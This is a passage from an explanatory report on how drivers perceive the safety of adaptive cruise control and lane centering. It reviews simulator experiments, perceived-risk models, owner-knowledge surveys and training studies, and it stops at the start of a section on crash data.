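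*I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) draws on 103 interviews with Tesla users from the same project. People with physical or visual impairments said they felt safer with the automation than driving by hand, while already nervous drivers tended to feel less safe with it. Understanding the system correctly did not guarantee that drivers used it properly.

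Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also propose that trust comes first and felt safety follows from it, the reverse of the order in Nordhoff's 2021 survey.

### When drivers switch the systems off

Drivers can choose not to use a feature that worries them. In the road trials, drivers used the automation selectively, as other drivers told Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios they did. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers used it more than 70 percent of the time, but less often in bad weather, heavy traffic, construction or other demanding conditions.

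Owners who switch these systems off in some places are partly using good judgment, since many systems are not meant for roundabouts or local roads. But an owner who always switches lane centering off before a difficult curve never feels it fail there, and may report in a survey that it never compromises safety. IIHS employees who kept everything switched on experienced more of these failures, so they may have rated the same car less favorably than an owner would.

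Surveys of users also leave out anxious owners who have stopped using a feature. Strayer and colleagues partly avoided this by giving the same people the same car for the whole trial, although a third of the participants missed at least one survey.

Drivers who leave ACC off may not notice that they follow other vehicles closely more often. The drivers in the Dutch trial were less comfortable using the Corolla's systems when traffic was unstable. On busy motorway stretches, however, automation reduced the moments spent less than 0.8 seconds behind another vehicle from 66.3 to 42.2 an hour.

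## Experiments that change how the system drives or what it shows

Cars on sale differ in many ways, so researchers who find that drivers trust one car's ACC more than another's cannot tell which difference mattered. In a simulator they can change only one thing, such as how late the car brakes, so if people then feel less safe, the design change is the cause. None of the experiments below compared ACC with conventional cruise control, so they show how strongly design can affect drivers' feelings, but not how much of the gap in the 2020 survey it explains.

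### How researchers model perceived risk

Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to the person in it, and researchers usually treat it as the reverse of perceived safety. Many models of it use two measures of how close a car is to the vehicle ahead:

time headway = gap ÷ own speed

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car is 15 meters behind another and both are doing 100 km/h, or 27.8 meters per second, the time headway is 15 ÷ 27.8, or 0.54 seconds. The time to collision is infinite, because the gap is not shrinking. If the car ahead slows to 90 km/h, the gap shrinks by 2.8 meters every second and the time to collision becomes 5.4 seconds. A short headway leaves little time to react if the car ahead brakes, while a short time to collision means the cars will soon collide at their current speeds. The shorter the time to collision, the faster the vehicle ahead appears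 to grow, which researchers call looming.

*Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 2022) derives a formula from such measures. Twenty-five people supervised a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway at 100 km/h. About once a minute, another vehicle merged 5, 15 or 25 meters ahead and then braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s² as the traffic slowed to 60 km/h. In one other event, the vehicle ahead braked hard and no vehicle merged. Each event happened twice, and after each one participants rated how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation.

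The formula for perceived risk, with braking written as a positive number, is

R = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(g) + 0.201 × b − 0.038 × y + 0.470 × f

where R is the rating from 0 to 10, ln is the natural logarithm, g is the smallest gap in meters during the event and b is how hard the vehicle ahead braked, in m/s². The driver has had a license for y years, and f is 1 for women and 0 for men.

Halving the gap adds about 1.7 points, whether it shrinks from 20 meters to 10 or from 6 to 3, because the effect of the gap is logarithmic. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 2, the score rises by 1.2 points. Twenty more years of driving experience lower it by about 0.8. It made no difference whether the vehicle ahead had just merged or had been there all along.

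The formula predicts the group's average rating of an event to within about 0.4 of a point, but its typical error in predicting one person's rating is 1.8 points. He, Happee and Wang (2023) add in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* that it holds only for gaps under 33 meters and braking between 2 and 8 m/s².

### Why late, hard braking feels dangerous

Suppose a car merges 15 meters ahead of a driver using ACC, with both cars doing 100 km/h. The merging car then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², down to 60 km/h. Consider two versions of ACC with invented settings. One starts braking half a second later and brakes just as gently. The other takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s².

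When the late version starts to brake, the merging car is 5 m/s slower than the driver's car, and the gap has shrunk by ½ × 2 × 2.5² = 6.25 meters, to 8.75 meters. The time to collision is 8.75 ÷ 5 = 1.75 seconds. The late version then slows 3 m/s² faster than the merging car, so the two cars reach the same speed after 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 seconds, while the gap shrinks by another 4.2 meters.

| | Early, gentle braking | Late, hard braking |
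|---|---|---|
| ACC starts to brake after | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| ACC brakes at | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Shortest time to collision | 9.7 s | 1.75 s |
| Smallest gap | 9.4 m | 4.6 m |
| Perceived risk for a man with ten years' driving experience | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The cars do not collide in either case. But with the late version they are 4.6 meters apart at 70 km/h, a headway of about a quarter of a second, and the driver cannot be sure the car will brake until it does. He and colleagues' second formula, which is for trust, subtracts 6.265 divided by the shortest time to collision. By this formula, trust is about 2.9 points lower on the same ten-point scale after the late braking.

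The simulated ACC in the Delft experiment responded to a merging vehicle only when its center crossed the lane line, which He and colleagues considered representative of current systems. The formula leaves out how hard the driver's own car brakes. The simulator also did not move, so participants saw the gap close but felt no jolt. Late braking might feel worse in a real car.

Most participants tolerated these events well. Only seven of the 25 pressed the brake, and 12 gave a trust rating of 7 or more after every event except the most extreme one, in which a vehicle merged 5 meters ahead and braked at 8 m/s². Three people nearly hit the vehicle in front during that event. He and colleagues left these three out when fitting the formulas, so the formulas do not reflect the most frightening experiences.

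Trust was 0.37 of a point higher the second time a participant met an event, but repetition did not significantly change perceived risk. Familiarity may therefore make drivers more willing to rely on a car without making a close call feel much safer, although two encounters in one drive are a weak test of this.

### Brief scares and steady unease

Someone who rates an event 5 out of 10 may have felt uneasy the whole time or only for a second. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*. In their study, 2,164 people watched six-second clips of 105 simulated motorway events online and rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10, which produced 141,628 ratings.

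The researchers then estimated how perceived risk rose and fell within each event. They assumed that every maneuver causes a quick rise and a slower decline, and based the shape of these curves on continuous ratings that people had given in a simulator. In nine simulator events kept aside for testing, the estimated curves differed from the continuous ratings by only 0.29 points on average.

Perceived risk stayed at about 5.4 throughout a clip in which the car followed another vehicle closely. In another clip, where the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, perceived risk peaked at 5.1 but averaged only 2.8. Softening only the hard braking would not reduce the steady unease of close following. Drivers could often reduce it by choosing a longer gap in the ACC settings, if they know the setting exists and the car offers a long enough gap.

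Real drivers may mind close following less than these online viewers did. The viewers had no control over the car and nothing to do but look for danger, so they probably noticed short gaps that a driver would ignore.

In a neural network that He and colleagues trained on the estimated curves, closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision mattered more while risk was rising, and the size of the gap and the car's speed mattered more while risk was falling. This suggests that ACC should not only avoid sudden closing but also restore a comfortable gap soon afterward. However, the network only shows which measurements predict the ratings, and people may judge risk in some other way.

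### What steering adds

The formula for merging vehicles covers only movement along the road, while the newer model by He and colleagues also covers sideways movement. It estimates how much a car would have to change its speed and direction to avoid a possible collision, and gives this more weight the faster the car is going. It also allows for imprecise steering, so a car that steers imprecisely should feel riskier near other traffic even if it stays in its lane. The model is easier to interpret than a neural network but less accurate, with an average error of 1.62 points in the online study, compared with 0.51 for the network.

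Researchers usually hold speed constant when they test how steering feels. In *A Method to Develop the Driver-Adaptive Lane-Keeping Assistance System*, for example, drivers in a simulator judged the steering at 80 km/h. Park, Han and Lee (2018), in *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective*, varied the strength of lane keeping assistance and how far the car drifted from the center of the lane before the system acted. Eighteen people in their twenties tried all nine combinations on a straight simulated highway. They first explored how the system felt, then drove while typing on a phone. The table gives the results for strength, measured as the twisting force on the wheel in newton-meters (Nm).

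| | 1 Nm | 2 Nm | 3 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving (standard deviation of lane position) | 0.44 m | 0.36 m | 0.26 m |
| Feeling of disturbance (0 to 100) | 18.0 | 33.0 | 50.8 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 100) | 27.4 | 57.1 | 50.8 |

With the weakest steering, the car weaved most and trust was 25.3 out of 100. The strongest steering held the lane best but disturbed drivers most, and they trusted it no more than the middle setting. Steering only after the car had drifted 0.8 meters also lowered satisfaction. Park and colleagues calculated that drivers would be most satisfied with a torque of 2.32 Nm applied once the car had drifted 0.27 meters.

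The experiment is good evidence that design affects trust, because the same people used every version and only the settings changed. It may also help explain why owners like lane keeping less than ACC. Steering that is firm enough to be reliable is also more intrusive, and a driver with a hand on the wheel feels every correction. However, the experiment measured trust rather than felt safety, and the road had no curves.

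*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) lists several studies by Rossner and Bullinger of how an automated car's path within its lane on rural roads affects perceived safety, including in curves and when meeting oncoming vehicles. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues compared three styles of highly automated driving on a British road using a moving simulator, which can add physical cues, but they asked about comfort and naturalness instead of safety.

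ACC may also lose track of the vehicle ahead in a bend and speed up, then brake when it finds the vehicle again. An experiment in the US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected* compared ordinary ACC with a connected version that exchanged data with the vehicle ahead. The simulated connected version sped up and slowed down less aggressively when the radar lost its target, and its drivers trusted their system more than drivers with ordinary ACC did.

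Resistance at the wheel is easiest to study when the driver and the automation steer in different directions. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook slower vehicles on a simulated two-way road, using a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, each sensing the other's force. In the other, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force, and resumed about a second after the driver let go.

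On every automated trip, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered toward a collision without warning. When drivers were steering together with the car, they reacted faster, kept a longer time to collision, and needed less force to correct the car. In both modes, the more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers wrote that resistance to their steering and unexpected movements reduced their sense of control, and that gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go improved it.

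George and colleagues predicted that drivers would feel less in control after reacting slowly to a failure, but drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control. A driver's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how well that driver will handle a failure. George and colleagues present the work mainly as a test of their method because the participants were few, young and mostly from one university.

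In that experiment the automation kept steering, but in the wrong direction, whereas in a silent disengagement it stops steering without telling the driver. Researchers can test silent disengagement by switching off steering support partway through a simulated drive and recording how long drivers take to respond and how far they drift. In an experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers occupied with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often after lane keeping failed silently. These measures show how dangerous the failure is, but not how anxious drivers become about another failure.

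### Speed control alone and with steering

To test directly whether adding steering makes drivers feel less safe, experimenters could have the same people drive the same route with conventional cruise control, ACC alone, and ACC plus lane centering, in random order. Such experiments are rare, and most similar ones leave out a condition.

In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) had the same drivers use manual control, Level 2 and Level 3 in a simulator, but not ACC alone. Drivers accepted both kinds of automation and generally preferred Level 3, which fits the idea that supervising is unpleasant in itself. But they may have preferred Level 3 for its convenience, because the car overtook slower vehicles when the driver used the indicator. At Level 2, drivers had to take over to do so.

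*Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (US Department of Transportation, 2022) summarizes a simulator study of connected ACC and lane keeping assist as two Level 1 systems. The researchers studied how drivers' performance and monitoring changed over time, not whether the combination felt safer than either feature alone. In the road trial by Reagan and colleagues, the same people rated both ACC and lane centering in each car, but only after driving with both.

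The experiment by George and colleagues comes close to comparing driver assistance with cruise control. The car held a constant speed throughout, and drivers rated how safe they felt after steering by themselves and after steering with assistance. But the manual drive always came first, the drivers had no pedals, and every assisted drive included a failure that would have caused a crash. A lower safety score with assistance would therefore be weak evidence about how safe drivers feel when lane centering works normally.

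### Displays and warnings

Much of the research on displays concerns takeover requests, which warn the driver to take control. But a car cannot warn the driver about a hazard it has not detected. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display could help by constantly showing what the car had detected and where it planned to go.

Researchers put 48 drivers who were familiar with driver assistance features in a moving simulator and projected the display onto the view of the road. One group saw colored boxes around detected objects, another saw a green line along the planned path, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The car failed to respond to a hazard six times, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. The displays gave a clue each time, because the box was missing or the green line ran straight into the hazard.

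| Display, compared with none | Awareness of the situation | Trust | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around objects | Rose by 0.61 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Planned path | No significant change | Rose by 15.5 | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | Rose by 20.8 | No significant change |

Trust scores averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91, so the increases are large. They are also worrying, because the car had failed in all six hazards and drivers who saw its plans still trusted it more than those who saw nothing. The boxes made drivers more aware of their surroundings but did not significantly raise trust.

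In a further analysis, all three displays made a successful takeover more likely by improving awareness, and none had a significant direct effect on takeover success. Drivers trusted the combined display most, but the boxes alone gave them the most awareness, perhaps because showing both kinds of information cluttered the view.

Perceived safety depended more on the hazard than on the display. Drivers rated their safety about half a point higher when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first (answers ranged from 1 to 6). Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that the displays affected perceived safety, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 0.1). With only 12 drivers per display, the study had a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a real one.

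Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, compared the influence of what people hear about automated cars with the influence of what the cars do. Seventy people watched videos of two real driverless taxi rides. One went smoothly. In the other, the car could not get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from its remote support team and did not clearly explain the problem. Beforehand, some participants had seen a video about the dangers of automated cars, some had seen one about their benefits and the rest had seen neither. This last group gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

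| | Smooth ride | Ride with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 3.86 | 5.40 |
| Trust | 5.18 | 3.39 |
| Anxiety | 3.05 | 4.61 |
| Confidence | 5.16 | 2.97 |

The introductory videos strongly affected trust before the rides. After the rides, they made no significant difference to perceived risk or trust, while the car's errors had a large effect on both. Avetisyan and colleagues estimate that loss of confidence accounts for 46.7 percent of the errors' effect on trust, and anxiety for 17.7 percent. They estimated each emotion's share separately, and people rated their emotions and trust at about the same time, so these figures do not prove that the emotions came first.

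This result is limited evidence that design affects felt safety more than information does. The viewers watched a robotaxi as if they were passengers, so they had nothing to supervise, and a short film about accident rates does not teach anyone how to use a system. The two rides were also separate real journeys, so they differed in more than the errors. Still, having read that a car is safe is unlikely to reassure drivers much when they have just seen it make a mistake.

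### What a simulator cannot show

People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, so they might rate dangerous events as less frightening than they would on the road, although instructions to look out for danger could have the opposite effect. The difference between the scores for two versions of a system is probably more reliable than either score alone, because drivers rate both versions in the same artificial setting. Even that difference may change on the road, where drivers feel the car brake and sway.

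Drivers also behave differently on real roads than in simulators. Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers took to switch between automated and manual control, first in a simulator and then on the road with a similar group. According to *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*, the switches were about 30 percent faster on the road. These were not emergencies, so the times are a poor guide to how fast drivers would react to a hidden failure.

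Experiments also expose drivers to trouble far more often than ordinary driving does. Drivers in the study by He and colleagues met 20 close merges or hard stops in one drive, and those in the study by George and colleagues expected failures because the instructions warned them. Owners may drive for months without a comparable event, which leaves them less prepared for one but also gives them more time to relax. Many participants were also young adults recruited through universities.

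A display that makes drivers feel safer may not reduce their risk, and could increase it if they stop watching the road. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers saw the planned path for only a single drive, and repeated failures during that drive gave them good reason to stay alert. After months of seeing the green line in the right place, drivers might check it less often, and a line that ran through a pedestrian would then help only those who happened to be looking.

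## What drivers know and what teaching them changes

If drivers feel uneasy because nobody has taught them, we would expect them to know little about their cars and to feel safer once taught. Many surveys confirm that drivers know little. Experiments on teaching are rarer, and most measured outcomes such as drivers' knowledge, their trust in the system, or how fast they reacted when it failed, rather than how safe they felt. Teaching can change these outcomes in opposite directions. For example, a driver who learns that ACC may miss a motorcycle might trust it less and brake sooner.

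### Owners who don't know what their cars have

Le Page and colleagues had to rely on respondents to say which features their cars had. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked such answers against a catalogue from the US organization Consumer Reports. In summer 2025 they surveyed 1,487 people in the United States who owned or leased a model from 2021 or later that had both ACC and lane keeping assistance as standard. Anyone who said their car lacked one of these features was therefore almost certainly wrong.

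Even so, 17.1 percent said their car had no ACC, and 29.4 percent said it had no lane keeping. Although more respondents were wrong about lane keeping, slightly more were very or fully confident in their answer about it (77.5 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for ACC).

Owners of newer models did better. About 61 percent of people with a 2021 model were right about lane keeping, compared with more than 90 percent of people with a 2025 model. For ACC, the figure rose from about 80 to 94 percent. People who had driven their car for longer were more confident but not significantly more likely to be right.

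Respondents also ticked reasons for their confidence or doubt. Mohammad and colleagues analyzed confident and doubtful owners separately, looking for reasons that were unusually common among those who were right or among those who were wrong.

| | Right about the feature | Wrong about the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Had used it; a dealer had explained it | "I don't know" |
| Doubtful | Confusing names; unclear feedback from the car (mainly for ACC) | Had never tried it; had received no information |

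Among doubtful owners, those who were wrong mostly lacked information or experience, which teaching could supply, while those who were right tended to blame names and displays, which manufacturers choose. Among owners who correctly said they had ACC, 83 percent of those who found the car's feedback clear had used the feature. People have to use ACC to see much of its feedback, so this doesn't show that clear displays encourage use.

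Mohammad and colleagues recommend changes to both design and training. They want standard icons that show whether a feature is available and active, and a short demonstration when the buyer collects the car. They did not test either remedy in their survey, and could not detect the opposite mistake of claiming a feature the car lacks. Their respondents were younger than most new-car buyers and comfortable with online surveys, so drivers in general may know even less.

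In the 2020 survey, an owner who mistook ACC for ordinary cruise control would have reported ACC's bad moments under cruise control, which would make cruise control look worse and the gap smaller.

### What owners misunderstand about the features

Drivers who know that their car has ACC may still not know what it can't do. In a 2008 survey of 370 ACC owners by Jenness and colleagues, cited by McDonald and colleagues, 72 percent were unaware of some important limitations. About a quarter thought that ACC worked fairly well or perfectly on curvy roads or in stop-and-go traffic. The belief about stop-and-go traffic would not always be wrong today, because some newer systems can handle it.

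DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed owners and people who had never used the features. Their scoring gave more credit for confident correct answers and took more away for confident mistakes. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored 50 percent. Owners of adaptive cruise control (ACC) averaged 55.7 percent and people who had never used ACC averaged 53.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

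DeGuzman and Donmez also separated what drivers knew from their general tendency to say yes. Given one true and one false statement about what ACC can do, the average owner would favor the true one about 62 percent of the time and the average non-user 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The main difference between the groups was that owners were more inclined to agree that ACC could do whatever the question described. Both groups wrongly answered 39 to 45 percent of the questions on which a mistake meant overrating the system, but fewer than 25 percent of those on which a mistake meant underrating it. For example, 37 percent of owners with lane keeping thought it would steer around a hazard.

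Drivers also judge their own knowledge poorly. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China, nearly all men and about half Tesla owners. Respondents rated their familiarity with the systems 8.2 out of 10 on average, but only 27 (9 percent) had a relatively strong mental model of ACC and lane centering. The 2020 survey measured knowledge only through self-ratings like these.

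### How drivers learn

Few of the owners McDonald and colleagues surveyed had looked for information beyond the dealership, the owner's manual and trial and error. Only about one in ten had searched the internet.

Dealers vary a good deal in how well they explain safety technology. McDonald and colleagues describe a study by Abraham and colleagues in which researchers posed as shoppers at 18 dealerships selling six brands. Only six salespeople explained the technology thoroughly, four explained it poorly, and two gave wrong information that mattered for safety. Salespeople at the Ford and Chevrolet dealerships gave the weakest explanations and said their dealership had never given them hands-on training. The shoppers said they had just started looking, so a buyer collecting a car might have heard more. But Mohammad and colleagues, citing Boelhouwer and colleagues among others, say that dealers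 usually teach buyers only briefly, if at all.

IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022) reports on a survey of 402 new-car buyers and 362 used-car buyers, all of whom had 2016 to 2019 models with assistance features as standard. Among the new-car buyers, 84 percent knew their car had blind spot warning, compared with 72 percent of the used-car buyers. Only about two-thirds of the new-car buyers could give an acceptable description of ACC.

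A larger share of used-car buyers than new-car buyers said that the salesperson had discussed the features at length, demonstrated them on a test drive and provided online training, yet the used-car buyers knew less. Reagan, who ran the survey, suspects that used-car sellers give information that isn't very useful. Buyers may also remember these conversations badly. Either way, the amount of teaching drivers report is a poor guide to what they learned.

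In the IIHS survey, the more buyers knew about the features, the more they trusted them. But DeGuzman and Donmez found that among people who had never used the systems, those who knew more trusted them less, with correlations of −0.29 for ACC and −0.17 for lane keeping. Among owners, they found that knowledge and trust were unrelated.

IIHS tested whether buyers knew that their car had a feature and could describe what it does, while DeGuzman and Donmez also asked about many situations that a feature handles poorly. Drivers may trust ACC more after learning what it is for, but less after learning where it fails.

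Learning by trial and error also has mixed effects. In the data collected by DeGuzman and Donmez, it was the only way of learning associated with a better understanding of ACC. But lane keeping owners who had learned this way trusted the feature less than other owners did. They may have discovered its faults, or a bad surprise may have prompted them to experiment.

### What people hear before they drive

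Beggiato and Krems ran the clearest experiment on information and trust, which the dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation* describes in detail. The researchers selected 51 of 396 applicants to form comparable groups, and each group read a different description of the same ACC system. All participants then used that system to drive the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks.

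| Description that drivers read | What happened to trust |
|---|---|
| Correct, including the problems that would occur | Rose steadily |
| Idealized, leaving out the problems | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Overcritical, adding problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily |

Drivers who knew about the failures in advance kept gaining trust in the ACC, while those who did not know kept losing it. The ACC failed in the same places for everyone, so only the information could explain the difference. This supports the training explanation better than any survey does. The idealized description resembles what an owner might pick up from advertising, and that owner might come to distrust an ACC that works as its maker intended.

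The experiment also measured how closely drivers watched the road by counting how often they completed a visual task during each drive. The researchers reasoned that an alert driver would pause the task when trouble was likely. Drivers given the correct description cut back on the task before ACC reached its limits, while those given the idealized description did so only after a failure had surprised them. Teaching therefore improved both trust and attention in this experiment.

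Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred forgot them quickly and were less watchful by the second drive. Warning people too much did little lasting harm to their trust.

In a companion study on real roads, 15 people with no experience of ACC read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Trust grew according to the power law of learning, which in its simplest form is

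T(n) = a × n^b

where T(n) is trust after n drives, a is trust after the first drive and b sets how fast it grows. Each doubling of the number of drives raises trust by the same percentage. If b were 0.1, an invented value, trust would rise by about 7 percent from the first drive to the second, and by another 7 percent from the second to the fourth. Most of the change therefore comes early. In the study, trust leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving.

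If that holds for ordinary owners, unfamiliarity with ACC should not keep a well-informed driver uneasy for months. But a driver who misunderstands the system may come to trust it less with practice, as the idealized group did. The road study had no untaught group, so it cannot show how much the manual contributed.

Drivers also learn about a system from its name and marketing. In an experiment by Singer and Jenness for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90 people drove the same partially automated car. As Autonomous Vehicle International reported, half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limitations and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterward, and in some cases overconfident. The name and the training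 changed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

DeGuzman and Donmez note that even after this training, most participants thought the system would probably or definitely avoid hitting a slow motorcycle or a car ahead that braked suddenly. They also describe a simulator study by Körber and colleagues in which training that played down an automated system's limitations raised trust. Drivers who had been trained this way took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road, and drivers with more trust looked at the road less. Drivers who feel safer after training that plays down a system's limitations may therefore be in more danger.

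These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, in which introductory videos about automated cars no longer affected trust after people watched a ride. Those videos covered the general dangers or benefits of automated cars, whereas Beggiato and Krems told people exactly which problems to expect. Specific information is more likely to change how a driver interprets a particular failure.

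### Six months of ownership compared with a lesson

Many drivers would rather learn by driving than by reading, so researchers have compared experience with teaching. In *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues used screening and training to form two groups, one with a strong mental model of ACC and one with a weak one. Both groups then drove a simulated motorway that included situations ACC could not handle.

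In three of the events, ACC did not respond to a hazard ahead (a slow motorcycle, a work zone or a vehicle drifting toward the edge of its lane), and the driver had to brake or steer. Drivers with strong mental models reacted sooner in all three. Some of the difference may come from the screening, since people who already understood ACC may have been more careful drivers.

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with ACC. Thirty-seven of them completed the six-month study and took the same test of ACC knowledge six times. The test had 20 true-or-false questions and three scenarios in which they had to predict what the car would do.

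| Average score | First test | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| What ACC does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| What ACC cannot do | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| All questions | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence in the answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically significant. From the start, owners understood what ACC does, but even after six months they got about a third of the questions about its limits wrong.

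Carney and colleagues divided the owners by their final scores and confidence. Eighteen had strong mental models by the end and 19 had weak ones, including 12 who were highly confident. The published group averages imply that the strong group had started at about 70 percent and the weak group at about 68 percent, so the gap between them was much wider by the end. Some of that widening is an artifact, because a group chosen for its high final scores will include people who were lucky on the last test, but owning the car still did not reliably teach people how it worked.

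Twenty-seven of the owners then drove the same simulated events as the earlier groups. They scored between the weak and strong groups on the knowledge test. They reacted sooner than the weak group when the vehicle ahead drifted to one side, and later than the strong group when the motorcycle appeared. They did not differ significantly from either group in the work zone.

Among these 27 owners, knowledge scores did not predict reaction times. When Carney and colleagues combined all three groups, people with higher scores reacted faster in every event. Much of that link may come from the difference between two groups that the researchers had deliberately made different. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey later concluded in *Longer-term exposure vs training* that six months of use did not match a short but extensive introduction.

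The quality of drivers' experience matters as well as the amount. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* describes an experiment in which some new users drove through a wider range of situations that tested ACC. After the first session, these drivers understood the system as well as the other group did by the fourth.

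This could explain why some owners learn much more than others from using ACC. An owner whose daily route has no work zones or sharp curves may drive for months without meeting most of ACC's limits. Another might meet several in the first week. That owner would probably learn more, but would also have more reason to say that ACC had compromised their safety. A survey could then find that better-informed owners felt less safe, even though their knowledge had not caused the unease.

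Carney and colleagues found evidence that a good lesson improves owners' knowledge, and perhaps their reaction time, more than unaided practice does. They did not ask owners how safe they felt or how much they trusted ACC, so the study does not show whether a lesson makes driving feel safer.

### Teaching the limits or teaching the driver's role

Carney and colleagues want training to concentrate on what ACC cannot do, which drivers understand least. But manuals list many limits, and drivers forget the ones they never encounter. In a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) therefore developed an alternative that emphasizes the driver's responsibility for watching the road. A driver trained this way watches the curve ahead without first judging whether ACC can handle it.

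DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared the two approaches in remote face-to-face sessions. They found no difference in what people knew or how much they intended to rely on the systems. Both approaches lowered trust in situations where the systems may not work.

That is a good result for calibration, but it might not please a carmaker that wants customers to feel at ease. If the drivers then felt uneasy in such a situation, the training would have worked, though in a survey like the one from 2020 they might say that the feature compromised their safety more often than before.

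In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do after training. Drivers used assistance features in a simulator while a system monitored their attention. Some had learned about the features' limits, some had learned about their own responsibility, and others had received no training.

Drivers who had been taught about their responsibility took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at a second task than drivers who had been taught the system's limits or nothing at all, when nothing on the road hinted at trouble. When drivers needed to act, those taught the limits took over more slowly than both other groups, so this teaching seems to have slowed them down. They may have spent time working out whether the situation was one of those limits, though the experiment does not establish the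 reason. Responsibility training helped more in events it had covered, which suggests that examples still matter.

Drivers who know a system's limitations may still fail to react. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which drivers of a car with ACC and lane keeping approached a stationary inflatable vehicle. All had been trained on the systems' limitations, and they saw the obstacle before impact, but 28 percent did not act in time to avoid it. In interviews, many of these drivers said they had trusted or expected the car to deal with it.

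The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, 60 people in three groups all learned what each feature was for, how to turn it on and off, and what its limitations were, and the researchers varied the rest of the content. In the other, they varied the style and delivery of the training. They measured knowledge, decisions, driving performance and drivers' own evaluations. Because every group in the experiment on content received the basic lesson, it does not show how trained drivers differ from untrained ones.

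Another approach is to teach drivers through the car itself. The dissertation on the ACC experiments recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of limits they have not encountered, because this knowledge fades. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, studied whether meaningful system names and short on-screen reminders of the driver's responsibility could help people understand their role. Such reminders are both training and design, so a trial that found a benefit from them would not show that either one alone was the solution.

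### Whether teaching closes the gap

None of these experiments shows that training makes drivers feel as safe with the newer features as with conventional cruise control. The researchers did not set out to compare ACC with cruise control, and they measured trust, knowledge or behavior rather than how often drivers felt unsafe. Beggiato and Krems came closest by showing that drivers' trust in the same ACC can rise or fall depending on the information they receive. But informed drivers might still trust ACC less than ordinary cruise control, which never has to detect anything.

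A direct test would teach half of a group of ACC owners and later ask both halves the 2020 question. If training closed the whole gap, from 30.4 percent for ACC to the 16.5 percent for cruise control, the trial would need about 140 owners in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If training closed half the gap, the trial would need about 640 in each. Beggiato and Krems had 17 people per group, and the AutonoDrive experiment had 45.

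The researchers would also have to record how drivers behaved, because training could make drivers more careful and still appear on the 2020 scale to have made matters worse. An owner who has never noticed that ACC sometimes misses motorcycles might answer that it "never" compromises safety. After a good lesson, the same owner might answer "rarely" but cover the brake whenever a motorcycle is ahead, which would make motorcyclists safer.

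## What crashes and investigations show

Drivers who feel less safe with ACC than with conventional cruise control might be right. Crash records can test this only indirectly, because the studies below compared cars that have a feature with cars that lack it, usually without knowing whether the driver was using it. None compared crashes with ACC on to crashes with conventional cruise control on. Most cars without ACC do have conventional cruise control, though (89.3 percent of owners in the 2020 survey said theirs had it), so if ACC made driving more dangerous, the cars that have it should crash more often.

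### Emergency braking helps a lot and lane features a little

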